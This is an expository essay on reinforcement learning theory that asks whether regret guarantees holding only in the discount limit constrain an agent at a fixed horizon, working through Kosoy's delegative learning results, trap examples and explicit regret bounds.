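# Whether asymptotic regret guarantees constrain an agent's behaviour in finite time

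## What a regret guarantee in the discount limit says

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn how to act from rewards. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that by convention lies between 0 and 1. The agent's policy is the rule for choosing its next action, possibly with some randomness, based on everything it has seen so far. Theorists usually assume that the agent faces one of many environments and does not know which. The agent's regret is the difference between what it could have earned had it known its environment and what it earns.

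Some theorems guarantee only that an agent's regret tends to zero as the agent gives more and more weight to the distant future. Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher who uses learning theory to study AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want from them), has built much of her work on such guarantees. The obvious objection is that any real agent weights the future in one particular way, so a result about the limit might not stop it from doing great harm in its first few steps. The strength of this objection depends on exactly what tends to zero and what stays fixed as it does.

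### Discounting, value and regret

An agent that runs forever can collect infinite total reward, so theorists weight later rewards less. A reward n steps ahead has weight γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is a number below one. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is the effective horizon, H, which is roughly the number of steps that carry most of the weight.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon H | Share of the weight on the first step | Share of the weight on the first H steps |
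|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |

More than a third of the weight lies beyond the horizon H, so it is only a rough cutoff. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, define the horizon more flexibly as the smallest number of steps after which at most a share ε of the weight remains. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 5%, this is 299 steps, about three times H.

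Multiplying the discounted sum by (1−γ) gives the normalised value:

(1−γ) · (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

This is a weighted average of the rewards, so it lies between 0 and 1 whatever γ is, and one can compare agents with different horizons. Write V(π, μ, γ) for the normalised value that policy π achieves in expectation in environment μ, and V*(μ, γ) for the best that any policy could achieve there. Then

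regret(π, μ, γ) = V*(μ, γ) − V(π, μ, γ).

The benchmark V* is the value of a policy that is optimal for μ from the first step. A regret of 0.05 means that the agent's expected weighted average reward is 0.05 below V*.

Much of the literature leaves out the normalisation and counts the total reward lost over the horizon, which is larger by a factor of H. Regret is called linear if this total loss grows in proportion to H, in which case the normalised regret stays above some positive constant. It is called sublinear if the total loss grows more slowly than H, in which case the normalised regret tends to zero. Normalised regret can therefore tend to zero even if the total loss grows without end, as long as the loss grows more slowly than the horizon.

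### Traps

Most mistakes lose a smaller fraction of the total reward as the horizon lengthens. Only the exceptions matter for the objection. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. The agent starts in a state where action a gives a reward of 1 at every step. Action b moves it to another state, where it stays forever and receives 0 whatever it does.

If the agent plays a ten times, collecting ten rewards, and then plays b, it misses every reward from the eleventh step on, so its regret is γ¹⁰. That is 0.35 when γ = 0.9, 0.90 when γ = 0.99 and 0.99 when γ = 0.999. The regret grows because a longer horizon puts more of the total weight on rewards after the mistake. If the mistake instead forfeited only the eleventh reward and left the agent where it was, the regret would be (1−γ)γ¹⁰, or about 0.035, 0.009 and 0.001 at the same discount factors.

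A trap is an action or state that loses the agent a share of normalised value that does not shrink as γ approaches one. Kosoy makes this precise for finite Markov decision processes, which are environments with finitely many states and actions where the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next. For each action in a given state, the best normalised value still attainable after it approaches a limit as γ approaches one. The actions with the highest limit do not enter traps, and all the others do. In the example, the limits are 1 for a and 0 for b.

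By this definition, a state with no exit is not necessarily a trap. If every policy eventually ends up in it, as may be true of the heat death of the universe, no action loses anything compared with the best available one. Kosoy has made this point herself. The distinction between slips and traps is sharp only in the limit. She has added that the concept of a trap becomes fuzzy at a fixed discount factor, where it just means an action that loses a substantial fraction of the value.

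### Policy families and learnable classes

Kosoy's definition of learning, which dates from 2017, does not apply to a single policy. It applies to a policy family, meaning a separate policy π_γ for each discount factor (she calls this a "metapolicy"). A policy family learns a class of environments if, in every environment of the class, its regret vanishes as γ approaches one. In symbols, for every μ in the class,

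V*(μ, γ) − V(π_γ, μ, γ) → 0 as γ → 1.

A class is learnable if some policy family learns it. Here μ includes both the reward function and the environment's dynamics, so the agent may be uncertain about either. Kosoy uses a time scale t instead of γ, with γ = e^(−1/t), and t is nearly equal to H (when γ = 0.99, t is about 99.5).

The formula uses γ twice, once to set the standard for judging the agent and once to select the agent. Lengthening the horizon therefore gives a different agent, designed for the longer horizon and judged over it, rather than a longer look at the same agent.

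A class of two environments shows how learning works under this definition. In the first, action a always gives reward 1 and action b always gives 0; in the second, the rewards are swapped. Neither contains a trap. Consider the policy "try a once, then keep to whichever action gives reward 1". It has no regret in the first environment. In the second it loses only the first reward, so its regret is 1−γ, which is 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 at the discount factors in the table. The regret tends to zero as γ approaches 1, so the class is learnable. Finding the better action takes a fixed number of steps, and those steps matter less as the horizon grows. Most results of this type work the same way, although the number of exploratory steps usually has to grow with H too, but more slowly than H.

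A class with just one member is always learnable. For each discount factor γ, let π_γ be an optimal policy for that environment. Its regret is exactly zero, though the agent has learned nothing. Traps in the environment make no difference, because π_γ is chosen for this environment and already avoids them. Learnability is therefore a property of a set of environments rather than of a single environment, and it is a nontrivial condition only when the agent has something to find out. For example, no policy family learns the class made up of Kosoy's trap example and its mirror image, in which a is the fatal action.

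The dependence of the policy on γ can matter even when the agent knows everything. Imagine an environment in which the agent earns nothing while it waits, and may stop waiting whenever it likes. If it stops after n steps, it receives 1 − 1/(n+1) at every step from then on. Patience raises the reward but postpones it. When γ = 0.9 the best policy waits 3 steps, when γ = 0.99 it waits 9 or 10 (the two tie), and when γ = 0.999 it waits 31. The policy family made up of these choices has no regret at all. Yet no one policy does well at every horizon. If it stops at some point, its later rewards remain below 1 by a fixed amount, while an agent built for a longer horizon would have come closer to 1. If it never stops, it earns nothing. Randomising over the stopping time does not help either. Kosoy mentions this difference in general terms: for a single environment it may be impossible to find one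 policy with sublinear regret, although the class containing only that environment is learnable. (The difficulty needs an environment with infinitely many states, as this one has.)

### The limit in time and the limit in discount

Readers from other parts of the theory tend to take "asymptotically optimal" as a statement about time, which is its usual meaning. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) gave the standard definitions in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, with the policy and the way of discounting held fixed. At each moment, the gap is the difference between the best value anyone could obtain from the agent's current position and the value the agent will obtain from there. The policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap tends to zero with probability one in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap tends to zero on average over time, which allows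 the agent to keep exploring forever with decreasing frequency. A fixed policy can still act differently once it has learned something because, as Cohen and colleagues explain, a policy is a function of the whole history.

Because the comparison starts "from that same position", an agent can fall into a trap and still count as optimal. If the agent in Kosoy's example plays b at once, it earns 0 from then on, but so would the best policy if it took over, so the gap is zero at every later step. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) makes the same point with an agent that destroys itself on the first step. Such an agent meets the definition but is useless. Episodic learning theory often has a similar feature. Kosoy observes that one common definition of regret there takes the agent's past actions as given at the start of each episode, so an earlier fall into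 a trap no longer counts against the agent.

Optimality in the limit of time not only ignores traps but requires the agent to explore them. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves a result of this type for an agent that acts on environments sampled from its current beliefs. The paper acknowledges in its discussion that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because there might be treasure inside. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), such an agent must explore infinitely often, each time for an entire effective horizon. Cohen and colleagues proved that if no course of action in the true environment yields near-maximal reward forever, then a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability one and for every conceivable event, including its own destruction, either bring it about or lose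 the ability to do so.

Kosoy prefers the limit in discount because using a limit in time means giving up on most of the utility, a point she credits to the critic she was answering. For example, with γ = 0.99, an agent could earn nothing for its first 1,000 steps and act perfectly ever after. It would be optimal by the limit in time, but the steps after the thousandth carry only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, of the total weight, so its normalised value can be no higher than that. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* notes the same tension between discounting, which gives the present more weight, and a standard of optimality that concerns only the far future. The limit in discount removes this tension because regret is counted from the first step, so an agent that wastes its first ten horizons has a regret close to the maximum at every γ.

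*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* also counts a fixed policy's losses from the start. It defines regret over the first m steps, without discounting, as the most reward that any policy could expect to collect in those steps minus what the agent's policy expects to collect. This includes all the reward lost to traps during those steps. To show that this regret is sublinear, the paper has to assume that the environment is recoverable, which roughly means that an agent that has followed even the worst policy for a time can still regain most of the value by switching to the optimal one. Without some such assumption, the regret of a fixed policy with any chance of falling into a trap can grow linearly with m.

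In Kosoy's 2017 work, the agent can let an advisor choose its action. The advisor favours good actions but gives every action some positive probability. A reader objected that an agent relying on this advisor must have a positive probability of entering a trap, so its regret must be linear and, contrary to Kosoy's claim, it cannot attain most of the value.

Kosoy answered that the reader was thinking of a fixed policy. If a fixed policy has a chance p of entering a trap, its total loss over t steps grows at least linearly, on the order of p·t. In her setting, both the agent's policy and the advisor's depend on the time scale t, so the chance is a function p(t). If p(t) tends to zero, p(t)·t grows more slowly than t, so the regret is sublinear even though p(t) is positive for every t. She added that replacing the cut-off after t steps with a smooth discount makes no real difference. The policy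 in her 2019 theorem on agents with an advisor has the same dependence. Kosoy notes that it is not "anytime", because its designer must set its parameters in advance for the intended discount factor.

Her answer is correct, but it also shows why the objection to limits has force. Suppose that entering a trap at the very start loses all the value. A fixed policy that enters it with probability 1% has a regret of 0.01 at every discount factor, so its regret does not vanish. The regret of a policy family that enters the trap with probability 1/√H does vanish, but at H = 10, 100 and 1,000 that probability is about 32%, 10% and 3%. The family with the guarantee is therefore more dangerous than the fixed policy at every discount factor in the table, and it becomes safer only when H exceeds 10,000.

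A commenter on *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, a post about agents that learn what people value, thought it should be possible to get a firmer guarantee than a limit, with a bound under which the agent is within a stated distance of optimal by a stated time with a stated probability. Kosoy's definition of learning contains no such numbers. It relates a family of agents to a limit that none of them reaches, and any agent that is actually run is one member of that family, with one γ.

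## What the limit alone permits and what it excludes

If regret tends to zero as γ approaches one, then for every tolerance there is some discount factor beyond which regret stays below that tolerance. The limit alone does not determine what that discount factor is, so someone who runs an agent with γ = 0.9999 cannot tell from the guarantee whether 0.9999 is close enough to one.

An asymptotic regret guarantee alone implies nothing about the agent at a given discount factor γ. If a policy family learns the class, we can replace its member at γ with any agent, even one that destroys everything it can on its first step. The altered family still learns the class, because changing a single member does not affect the limit. Every possible agent therefore belongs to some family that satisfies the guarantee.

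A defender of asymptotic results can object that nobody designs families like this, because designers write down one rule, such as "maximise expected value under this prior", and apply it at every discount factor. The objection has some force, so it is worth building less artificial bad families and checking how closely real learning algorithms resemble them.

### A bad opening

Suppose that none of the agent's actions are irreversible. In the simplest case, each action affects only the current reward. For each γ, let the agent choose the worst available action for the first √H steps and the best one after that. The first √H steps carry 1 − γ^√H of the total weight, so the regret is at most 1 − γ^√H.

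| Effective horizon H | Bad steps at the start | Regret at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 9.6% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% |

The number of bad steps grows without bound while the regret tends to zero. The guarantee still holds if √H is replaced by any function that grows more slowly than H. With H^0.9 bad steps, an agent with a horizon of 10,000 performs as badly as possible for almost 4,000 steps and has a regret of up to 33%. At a horizon of a million, the figures are about 250,000 steps and 22%.

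If the agent needs D steps on average to undo a mistake and get back to where it started, the regret bound rises slightly, to 1 − γ^(√H + D). This is about 2% for H = 10,000 and D = 100. The regret still tends to zero as long as D does not grow with the horizon.

Learning algorithms with proven regret bounds can perform poorly for an initial period that grows with the horizon H, as long as it shrinks as a fraction of H. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the 2017 post in which Kosoy introduced her agent with an advisor, gives an example with three actions. One leads to a trap, one earns 0 and one earns 1, and the agent does not know which is which. The advisor almost never chooses the trap, but it may only slightly prefer the action that earns 1 to the one that earns 0. The agent delegates to the advisor for on the order of H^(2/3) steps, then repeats the advisor's most frequent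 choice forever. If the constant factor is 1, the agent delegates for 100 steps when H = 1,000 and for 10,000 steps when H = 1,000,000. It loses about half the reward on each of these steps, so its regret is about 5% in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

Whether a regret of 1% is small depends on how the designer has scaled the rewards. Kosoy reminded one reader that nothing in her framework has infinitely negative value, since rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so a single bad reward can lower the value by at most 1−γ. Suppose a designer thinks one harmful step is a thousand times as bad as one idle step. The designer must then set harm at 0, idleness at 0.999 and useful work at 1. An agent that idles forever has a regret of 0.001. With H = 10,000, a harmful opening of 100 steps adds 0.01 to regret, ten times as much as idling forever. With H = 1,000,000, the opening contains 1,000 harmful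 steps and adds about as much as idling forever, even though the regret from the opening tends to zero as H grows.

### Bad at every realistic discount factor

In Kosoy's trap example, suppose the family plays the fatal action b immediately for every γ up to some γ₀ < 1, and the safe action a forever for every γ above γ₀. The regret is 1 up to γ₀ and 0 above it, so it tends to zero as γ → 1 for any choice of γ₀. If γ₀ = 1 − 10⁻¹², the agent plays the safe action only when its horizon exceeds a trillion steps, or about 32,000 years at one step per second.

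No one would choose such a threshold on purpose, but the 2017 theorem's assumptions allow one. The theorem requires that β, a parameter measuring how strongly the advisor prefers better actions, grow faster than H^(2/3). This condition applies only in the limit, so an advisor can satisfy it by choosing almost at random for every horizon up to a trillion steps and very carefully at longer ones. In the example with three actions, there are six ways to assign the three roles, and an agent that gets no useful advice cannot tell them apart. Averaged over the six, its first action is the trap about a third of the time, whatever its policy. The theorem still holds, but no agent, however well designed, could do better at those horizons.

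A threshold also appears in Kosoy's proof that a class of environments that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on is learnable if every finite subset of it is. The proof takes families that learn larger and larger finite sets and switches from each to the next as the horizon lengthens. At any one discount factor, the proof bounds the resulting agent's regret in only finitely many environments. Regret still vanishes in every environment because the finite sets eventually include each one, though an environment far down the list may not be included until the horizon reaches 10¹⁰⁰ steps. The definition of learning requires only that regret vanish in each environment separately, so there need not be any discount factor at which the agent does well in all of them.

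The same post does support the defender's point about natural rules. Kosoy proves that if such a class is learnable, an agent that maximises expected value under a prior covering the whole class learns it, so one simple rule, applied at every γ, is enough. However, this result also concerns only the limit. Kosoy remarks that the speed of convergence certainly depends on the prior, but she left analysing that dependence to later work.

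### A chance of ruin that shrinks slowly

A family can also take a random risk of falling into the trap. Suppose the agent in the trap example plays b on its first step with probability 1/log₁₀(H), and otherwise plays a forever. Because falling into the trap loses all the reward, the regret equals this probability. It is 50% at H = 100, 25% at H = 10,000 and 17% at H = 1,000,000, and it falls below 1% only when H exceeds 10¹⁰⁰. The regret still tends to zero as H grows, so the family satisfies the guarantee.

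Kosoy accepts that her agents take such risks. She told a reader of *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that "we can risk such an event" as long as the probability of falling into a trap goes to zero. Her theorem assumes much more about the advisor than the definition of learning requires of the agent. In the example with three actions, the advisor's chance of choosing the trap on any delegated step must eventually fall faster than exp(−H^(2/3)). If that condition already holds at H = 1,000, the chance is below 10⁻⁴³. A designer who could verify this about the advisor at the horizon in use would have a strong safety argument, but it would rest on the verified number, not on the limit.

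### What the limit excludes

The limit excludes early, permanent loss whose probability does not shrink. Suppose that, for discount factors arbitrarily close to one, a family has at least a 5% chance of entering a trap within its first 100 steps, and that the trap removes half of all later reward. At H = 10,000, the expected loss from the trap is at least 0.05 × 0.5 × γ¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0248, and this bound rises towards 0.025 as γ approaches one. Skilful play elsewhere cannot make up for this loss, so the family's regret does not vanish and the family fails the guarantee.

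"Early" here means early relative to the horizon H. The rewards after m horizons carry about e^(−m) of the weight, or 5% after three. The limit therefore excludes a trap that the agent enters after three horizons with a fixed probability, just as it excludes one entered at the start, but it does not exclude a trap entered after a number of steps that grows faster than H. An agent that acts perfectly for H·ln H steps and then loses all future reward has a regret of about 1/H. For H = 10,000, this agent acts perfectly for about 92,000 steps before failing permanently, and its regret is about 0.0001.

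Whether a harm is permanent in this sense depends on the rewards. If an agent burns down a forest that grows back, and rewards return to their old level, the limit permits the fire at every discount factor γ, however close to one. If one species never comes back and every later reward is lower by 0.0001, the fire is a trap. The limit excludes a family that keeps a fixed chance of starting the fire early on, because its regret cannot fall below roughly that chance times 0.0001. In this respect the limit is stricter than any single regret figure, because it excludes traps of every size. An agent with a regret of 1% at a given γ could still be certain to enter a trap that lowers rewards by half a per cent.

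Kosoy and a commenter on *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* disagreed about how many real harms are permanent. Kosoy had suggested assuming that a baseline policy never strays so far from the best course that returning to it would take too long. The commenter replied that in the real world returning is usually impossible. Kosoy thought that most superficially reasonable actions have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption could hold approximately. If she is right, learning becomes easier, but most of an agent's likely early mistakes are then recoverable, and the limit implies nothing about recoverable mistakes.

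In a comment on a follow-up by Kosoy, Michael Cohen, the lead author of the 2020 theorem on exploration and self-destruction, wondered whether her result deals with permanent loss at all. He noted her assumption that every state is reachable from the initial one, and concluded that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic decision processes, in which, roughly, the agent can always get back to where it was, so there are no traps. But that assumption does not rule out traps. In the trap example, the agent can reach both states from the start but cannot return from the second, so discarding unreachable states leaves the trap in place.

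The objection to limits therefore succeeds completely against any claim about a single discount factor. The same is true for recoverable harm, because even a γ very close to one is compatible with thousands of bad steps. For permanent loss, the objection succeeds only in part. In each environment, and for any probability however small, there is a discount factor beyond which the chance of entering a given trap early stays below that probability, but the guarantee does not specify what that discount factor is.

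Kosoy defends the limit as a minimum requirement. In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, she claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have vanishing Bayesian regret, meaning regret averaged over environments according to some natural prior. She thinks that deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks, meets this requirement too, although nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior or the rate of convergence. The requirement is plausible for algorithms meant to work at ever longer horizons, since an algorithm that fails it keeps losing a fixed share of value however patient the agent becomes. But it is unreliable in both directions as a test of one agent, because an agent with a fixed 10⁻³⁰ chance of falling into a trap fails, while the gambler with a 25% chance at H = 10,000 passes.

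### The brick

A commenter on *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* raised this objection to Kosoy's definition of an "avoidable" event, which she uses for cases where the advisor becomes corrupt, for example because someone sabotages the channel between advisor and agent. In the commenter's summary, an event is avoidable if some policy family has vanishing regret and, with probability tending to one, avoids the event for a number of steps that grows more slowly than the horizon. The commenter imagined an agent that can dodge a brick, dodges on the first round and stands still on the second, so that the brick is certain to hit it. Being hit before round 3 is still "avoidable" under the definition, because the agent avoided the brick for one step, and one step counts as a number that grows more slowly than the horizon. The commenter concluded that the condition is meaningful only for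 lasting failures.

This criticism of the definition rests on a misreading. Kosoy requires the number of steps to grow *faster* than the horizon, and she explains this as being able to avoid the event "for a long time" while keeping most of the value. A family that stands still on round 2 therefore does not show that the event is avoidable. The event is avoidable because another family dodges both times.

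The example is still a sound criticism of the regret guarantee. Being hit once by a brick that does no lasting damage adds regret on the order of 1−γ, so the family that stands still has vanishing regret even though it could have avoided the brick. This is the same problem as the bad opening, with the opening shortened to a single step.

In her treatment of corruption, Kosoy also alters the reward so that once the event has happened, the agent's score is what it would earn by acting as badly as possible from then on. Under the altered reward, an agent hit by the brick loses almost the whole difference between the best policy and the worst. If that difference does not shrink with γ, the brick has become a trap, and a family with vanishing regret must dodge with a probability that tends to one. She proves that a family that learns the altered environment also learns the original one, provided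 that the event is avoidable. A designer can therefore make the asymptotic guarantee cover a particular recoverable harm, but must specify that harm beforehand. The guarantee still holds only in the limit, so at a given γ the agent may fail to dodge.

### "Safe not just asymptotically"

Cohen raised the general issue in 2019 in *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*. He had recently shown, under some assumptions, that a certain agent is "benign" with probability one in the long run (apparently the result in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*). He found this unsatisfying because an agent should ideally be safe for its entire lifetime, but he doubted that anyone could prove a result that strong.

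Cohen's argument assumes that the hardest part is already done and the agent knows what counts as evidence about human values. With the right observations, such an agent could come to believe almost anything about those values, presumably including that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays sometimes flip bits in computer memory, and there is a positive probability that they flip exactly the bits needed to produce those observations. So nobody can claim that the agent is safe for its entire lifetime with probability one. The argument no longer works in the long run, because the proportion of flipped bits settles at a tiny value that a competent learner can cope with. Cohen did not think the chance of such bit flips made the agent unsafe, and called it a risk he was willing to take. He was asking whether designers can aim for anything stronger than asymptotic safety.

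The commenter who suggested a bound with a stated time, tolerance and probability also objected to the title, arguing that Cohen had shown only that concrete results beyond asymptotic safety do not exist yet, not that value learning is *only* asymptotically safe. Cohen first replied that the cosmic rays do imply a strictly positive probability of dangerous behaviour. He then saw the point and asked whether the commenter would prefer a title like "Value Learning is not [Safe with Probability 1]". That title fits the argument better, because cosmic rays rule out certainty, but a proof that the chance of disaster over a lifetime is below one in a trillion is still possible.

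The example also separates Cohen's limit, which is in time, from Kosoy's, which is in the discount factor. Suppose that a flipped sequence early in the agent's life leads it to kill everyone, and that this happens with a tiny fixed probability whatever the discount factor. A guarantee in Cohen's limit can hold despite this loss, as it can despite any trap, but a guarantee in Kosoy's cannot, because a policy that knew the true values would have ignored the false evidence. To satisfy Kosoy's definition, agents built for longer horizons would have to gather more evidence before doing anything irreversible, so that cosmic rays would have to flip ever more bits. Another commenter similarly observed that as a single agent accumulates data, it should take more data to change its mind. The danger from false evidence is then greatest at the beginning, when a limit is least informative.

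Kosoy replied to Cohen that delegative reinforcement learning "is safe not just asymptotically". She explained that the agent delegates to an advisor whenever it is not sure that an action is safe, and that the advisor never enters a trap and has at least some small chance of taking the best action. Under these assumptions there is a regret bound, which she said means that the agent achieves nearly optimal expected utility "as the geometric time discount constant goes to 1".

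Taken literally, the gloss does not support the claim, because it is another discount-limit guarantee, which the bad opening, the distant threshold and the slowly shrinking gamble all satisfy. Her claim is right if "asymptotically" has Cohen's meaning, the limit in time, because her regret counts losses from the first step. Showing that it holds for an agent with a particular γ requires the bound itself, with its rate and constants. *New paper* (2019), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the abstract of the paper she was referring to, which presents a regret bound with an explicit rate and assumes neither episodes nor the absence of traps.

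Kosoy's answer also covers how the agent behaves at every γ. One suggestion in Cohen's thread was that the safety comes entirely from the agent taking only actions it has already seen the human take. "Not quite", Kosoy replied. The agent may take an action once it is confident enough that the advisor could take it, so it can generalise from what it has seen. Together with the assumption that the advisor avoids traps, this rule restricts the agent from its first step, which a limit alone does not do. But the rule's strictness depends on a threshold, and the value that gives the best regret bound tends to zero as γ approaches one. In her words, "the more long-term the plan is, the more cautious the AI becomes". With this threshold, an agent with a shorter horizon delegates less readily and accepts a larger chance of taking an action the advisor never would.

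## How fast regret falls, and when a bound begins to say something

The first reply to the objection is that many proofs give a rate as well as a limit. A rate is an explicit function of γ that regret stays below at every γ above some threshold. It removes the freedom that the bad families relied on. For example, if a theorem puts the regret of the agent at γ = 0.9999 below 0.05, an agent that destroys everything on its first step cannot take its place. But normalised regret never exceeds 1, so a bound of 1 or more is vacuous. Whether the reply works therefore depends on how large the bound is at a realistic γ.

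Kosoy's 2019 paper on agents with an advisor is a good test because it allows traps and states its rate in full.

### The 2019 delegation theorem

Kosoy assumes that the environment is one of N finite decision processes, which have the same states, actions and rewards but differ in where the actions lead. Each hypothesis also describes how the advisor behaves, so the agent is uncertain about the advisor too. The agent starts by giving each hypothesis probability 1/N.

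The advisor has to be "ε-sane", meaning that it never takes an action that enters a trap, and in every state it takes some long-term optimal action with probability above ε. With ε = 0.1, the advisor could choose badly almost nine times out of ten, as long as none of its mistakes is permanent.

The agent has two settings, an interval length T and a cutoff η, and it works as follows.

1. At the start of each interval of T steps, it draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and adopts the optimal policy for that hypothesis.
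2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still in play. If some hypothesis rules this out, the agent delegates the step to the advisor.
3. After each step, it updates its probabilities on what it has seen, including the advisor's choice if there was one, and deletes every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below η.
4. If it has deleted the very hypothesis it was following, it takes any action that passes the check until the interval ends, and delegates if no action does.

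The check in step 2 keeps the agent out of traps because a sane advisor never enters one. The deletions in step 3 let the agent take calculated risks. Without the deletions, a single far-fetched hypothesis could force the agent to keep delegating.

Kosoy also describes the environments with a quantity t̄. For each hypothesis, she takes the largest rate at which the best value attainable from any state changes as the discount factor moves from γ towards one, and t̄ is the average of these rates over the hypotheses. She explains that a non-fatal error reduces normalised value by at most about t̄/H. If t̄ = 9, such an error loses roughly as much value as going without reward for nine steps.

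### Four sources of loss

Theorem 1 bounds the agent's regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, by a constant C times the sum of four terms. With A actions and H = 1/(1−γ), the sum is

ηN + t̄/T + √(T·ln N / (ηH)) + (1/ε + A)·T·ln N / (η²H).

The first term, the only one that involves traps, covers the risk of deleting the true hypothesis. The agent can delete hypotheses at most N−1 times, and each time the chance that the true one is among them is at most η. Once the true hypothesis is gone, the agent may mistake a trap for a safe action, so the proof counts the whole value as lost.

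The second term, t̄/T, accounts for the fact that the agent may end an interval in a worse position than an optimal policy would have reached. This adds about t̄/H to the regret each time. Most of the weight is on about H/T intervals, so the total is about t̄/T.

The third term accounts for the reward the agent loses by following a wrong hypothesis within an interval. The agent loses reward this way only where the hypotheses disagree about the rewards, and there the rewards it receives are evidence about which hypothesis is true. The agent starts with ln N units of uncertainty and cannot remove more than that, so the total loss is limited.

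Delegation accounts for the fourth. Each time the agent delegates, it sees an action the advisor takes and gains information of at least order ηε. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most of order ln N/(ηε). The proof counts a whole interval, with weight T/H, toward the regret for each delegation. It also introduces an extra factor of 1/η because it compares the agent with one that has drawn the true hypothesis, which the agent may do with probability as low as η.

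The designer chooses the cutoff η and the interval length T, and both choices involve trade-offs. A low cutoff protects the true hypothesis but makes the agent delegate more. Long intervals reduce the number of switches but increase the regret from each wrong draw. If η shrinks as H^(−x) and T grows as H^y, the four terms shrink as H to the powers −x, −y, −(1−x−y)/2 and −(1−2x−y). With x = y = 1/4, all four exponents equal −1/4. A faster rate would require x and y to both exceed 1/4, but then the third term would shrink more slowly than H^(−1/4). The exponent 1/4 in Kosoy's result is therefore the best that these four terms allow, though a different proof or algorithm might improve on it.

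### The bound at a given discount factor

Corollary 1 puts these choices into the theorem. It bounds the regret under every one of the N hypotheses, not just on average:

regret < C · (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t̄ + 1) / H)^(1/4).

The corollary has two conditions on γ. First, γ must exceed the Blackwell threshold of every hypothesis, above which the optimal policy no longer changes as γ increases. Second, 1/H must be at most (t̄+1)³ · min(ε, 1/A) / (N² ln N).

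Suppose there are ten actions, ε = 0.1 and t̄ = 9. Kosoy does not specify C, so we assume C = 1. With N = 10 hypotheses, the second condition holds when H is at least 2.3, and with N = 2 it holds for every γ. The corollary therefore applies even when H is small, if the Blackwell thresholds are low. It gives the following bounds.

| Effective horizon H | Bound with N = 2 | Bound with N = 10 |
|---|---|---|
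| 100 | 3.1 | 46 |
| 10,000 | 0.97 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.31 | 4.6 |
| 10⁸ | 0.097 | 1.5 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.031 | 0.46 |
| 10¹² | 0.0097 | 0.15 |

With ten hypotheses, the bound drops below 1 only when H exceeds about 4.6×10⁸, and below 0.1 only at about 4.6×10¹². At one step per second, these horizons are 15 years and 146,000 years. With two hypotheses they fall to about 8.9×10³ and 8.9×10⁷ steps, or two and a half hours and just under three years. (Most of the dependence on N comes from demanding the bound under each hypothesis separately, which multiplies the average by N and so the required horizon by N⁴.)

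Even with ten hypotheses, very few for an agent that has to learn about the real world, the theorem implies nothing at horizons of up to a hundred million steps. This is partly because of the fourth root in the bound, so halving the bound takes a horizon 16 times as long.

Setting C = 1 is also generous, as the theorem's four terms show. At H = 4.6×10¹² with ten hypotheses, balancing the terms gives a cutoff of η = 0.001 and intervals of T = 1,000 steps.

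| Source of loss | Size of the term |
|---|---|
| Deleting the true hypothesis | 0.0100 |
| Ending intervals in a worse position | 0.0090 |
| Following a wrong hypothesis | 0.0007 |
| Delegating | 0.0100 |

The terms add up to about 0.03. Multiplying by N to cover every hypothesis gives 0.3, three times the corollary's figure. So even if the theorem's constant were 1, these settings would make the corollary's constant about 3, and the horizon needed for a bound of 0.1 would be about 80 times as long. Anyone relying on the bound for a real agent would first have to work out C from the proof.

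Corollary 1 also limits how often the agent delegates to its advisor. This matters because an agent that always delegates is no better than its advisor. If all actions are safe, for example, an advisor that acts at random counts as sane, and an agent that copies it forever keeps losing a fixed share of the reward. In the example with ten hypotheses and H = 4.6×10¹², again with C = 1, the agent has at most a 20% chance of delegating more than 8.2 million times, or about once per 560,000 steps of the horizon.

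### Vacuous bounds and lower bounds

An upper bound above 1 is compatible with any regret from 0 to 1, so the first table doesn't show that Kosoy's agent behaves badly for the first hundred million steps. The agent's actual regret can be tiny, as one can check by working through the algorithm by hand in a simple case.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one of two actions leads to reward 1 and the other to 0, and the agent has two hypotheses about which is which. The advisor picks at random. There are no traps, so the advisor is sane for any ε below one half, and t̄ is 1. Here the formula in the corollary reaches 1 at a horizon of about 355 steps, where balancing the terms gives intervals of four steps and a cutoff of 0.25. The agent draws the wrong hypothesis half the time. Its first action then reveals the mistake, but under step 4 of the algorithm it may keep taking the wrong action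 until the interval ends. After that it knows the truth, so it loses at most four rewards, with probability one half. Its regret is therefore at most 0.6%, while the bound at the same horizon is 100%.

Showing that an agent must do badly requires a lower bound, a theorem that every algorithm has at least a certain regret in some environment of a class. In the earlier example with three actions and an uninformative advisor, the lower bound came from the one-in-three chance of starting with the trap.

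*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) proves an upper and a lower bound on regret for the same undiscounted problem, both with explicit constants. The agent acts for T steps (T is now the total running time), and its regret is T times the best long-run average reward, minus the reward it collects. The environment has S states, A actions and a diameter D. The diameter is the largest expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another by the quickest policy for that pair, so a finite diameter rules out traps.

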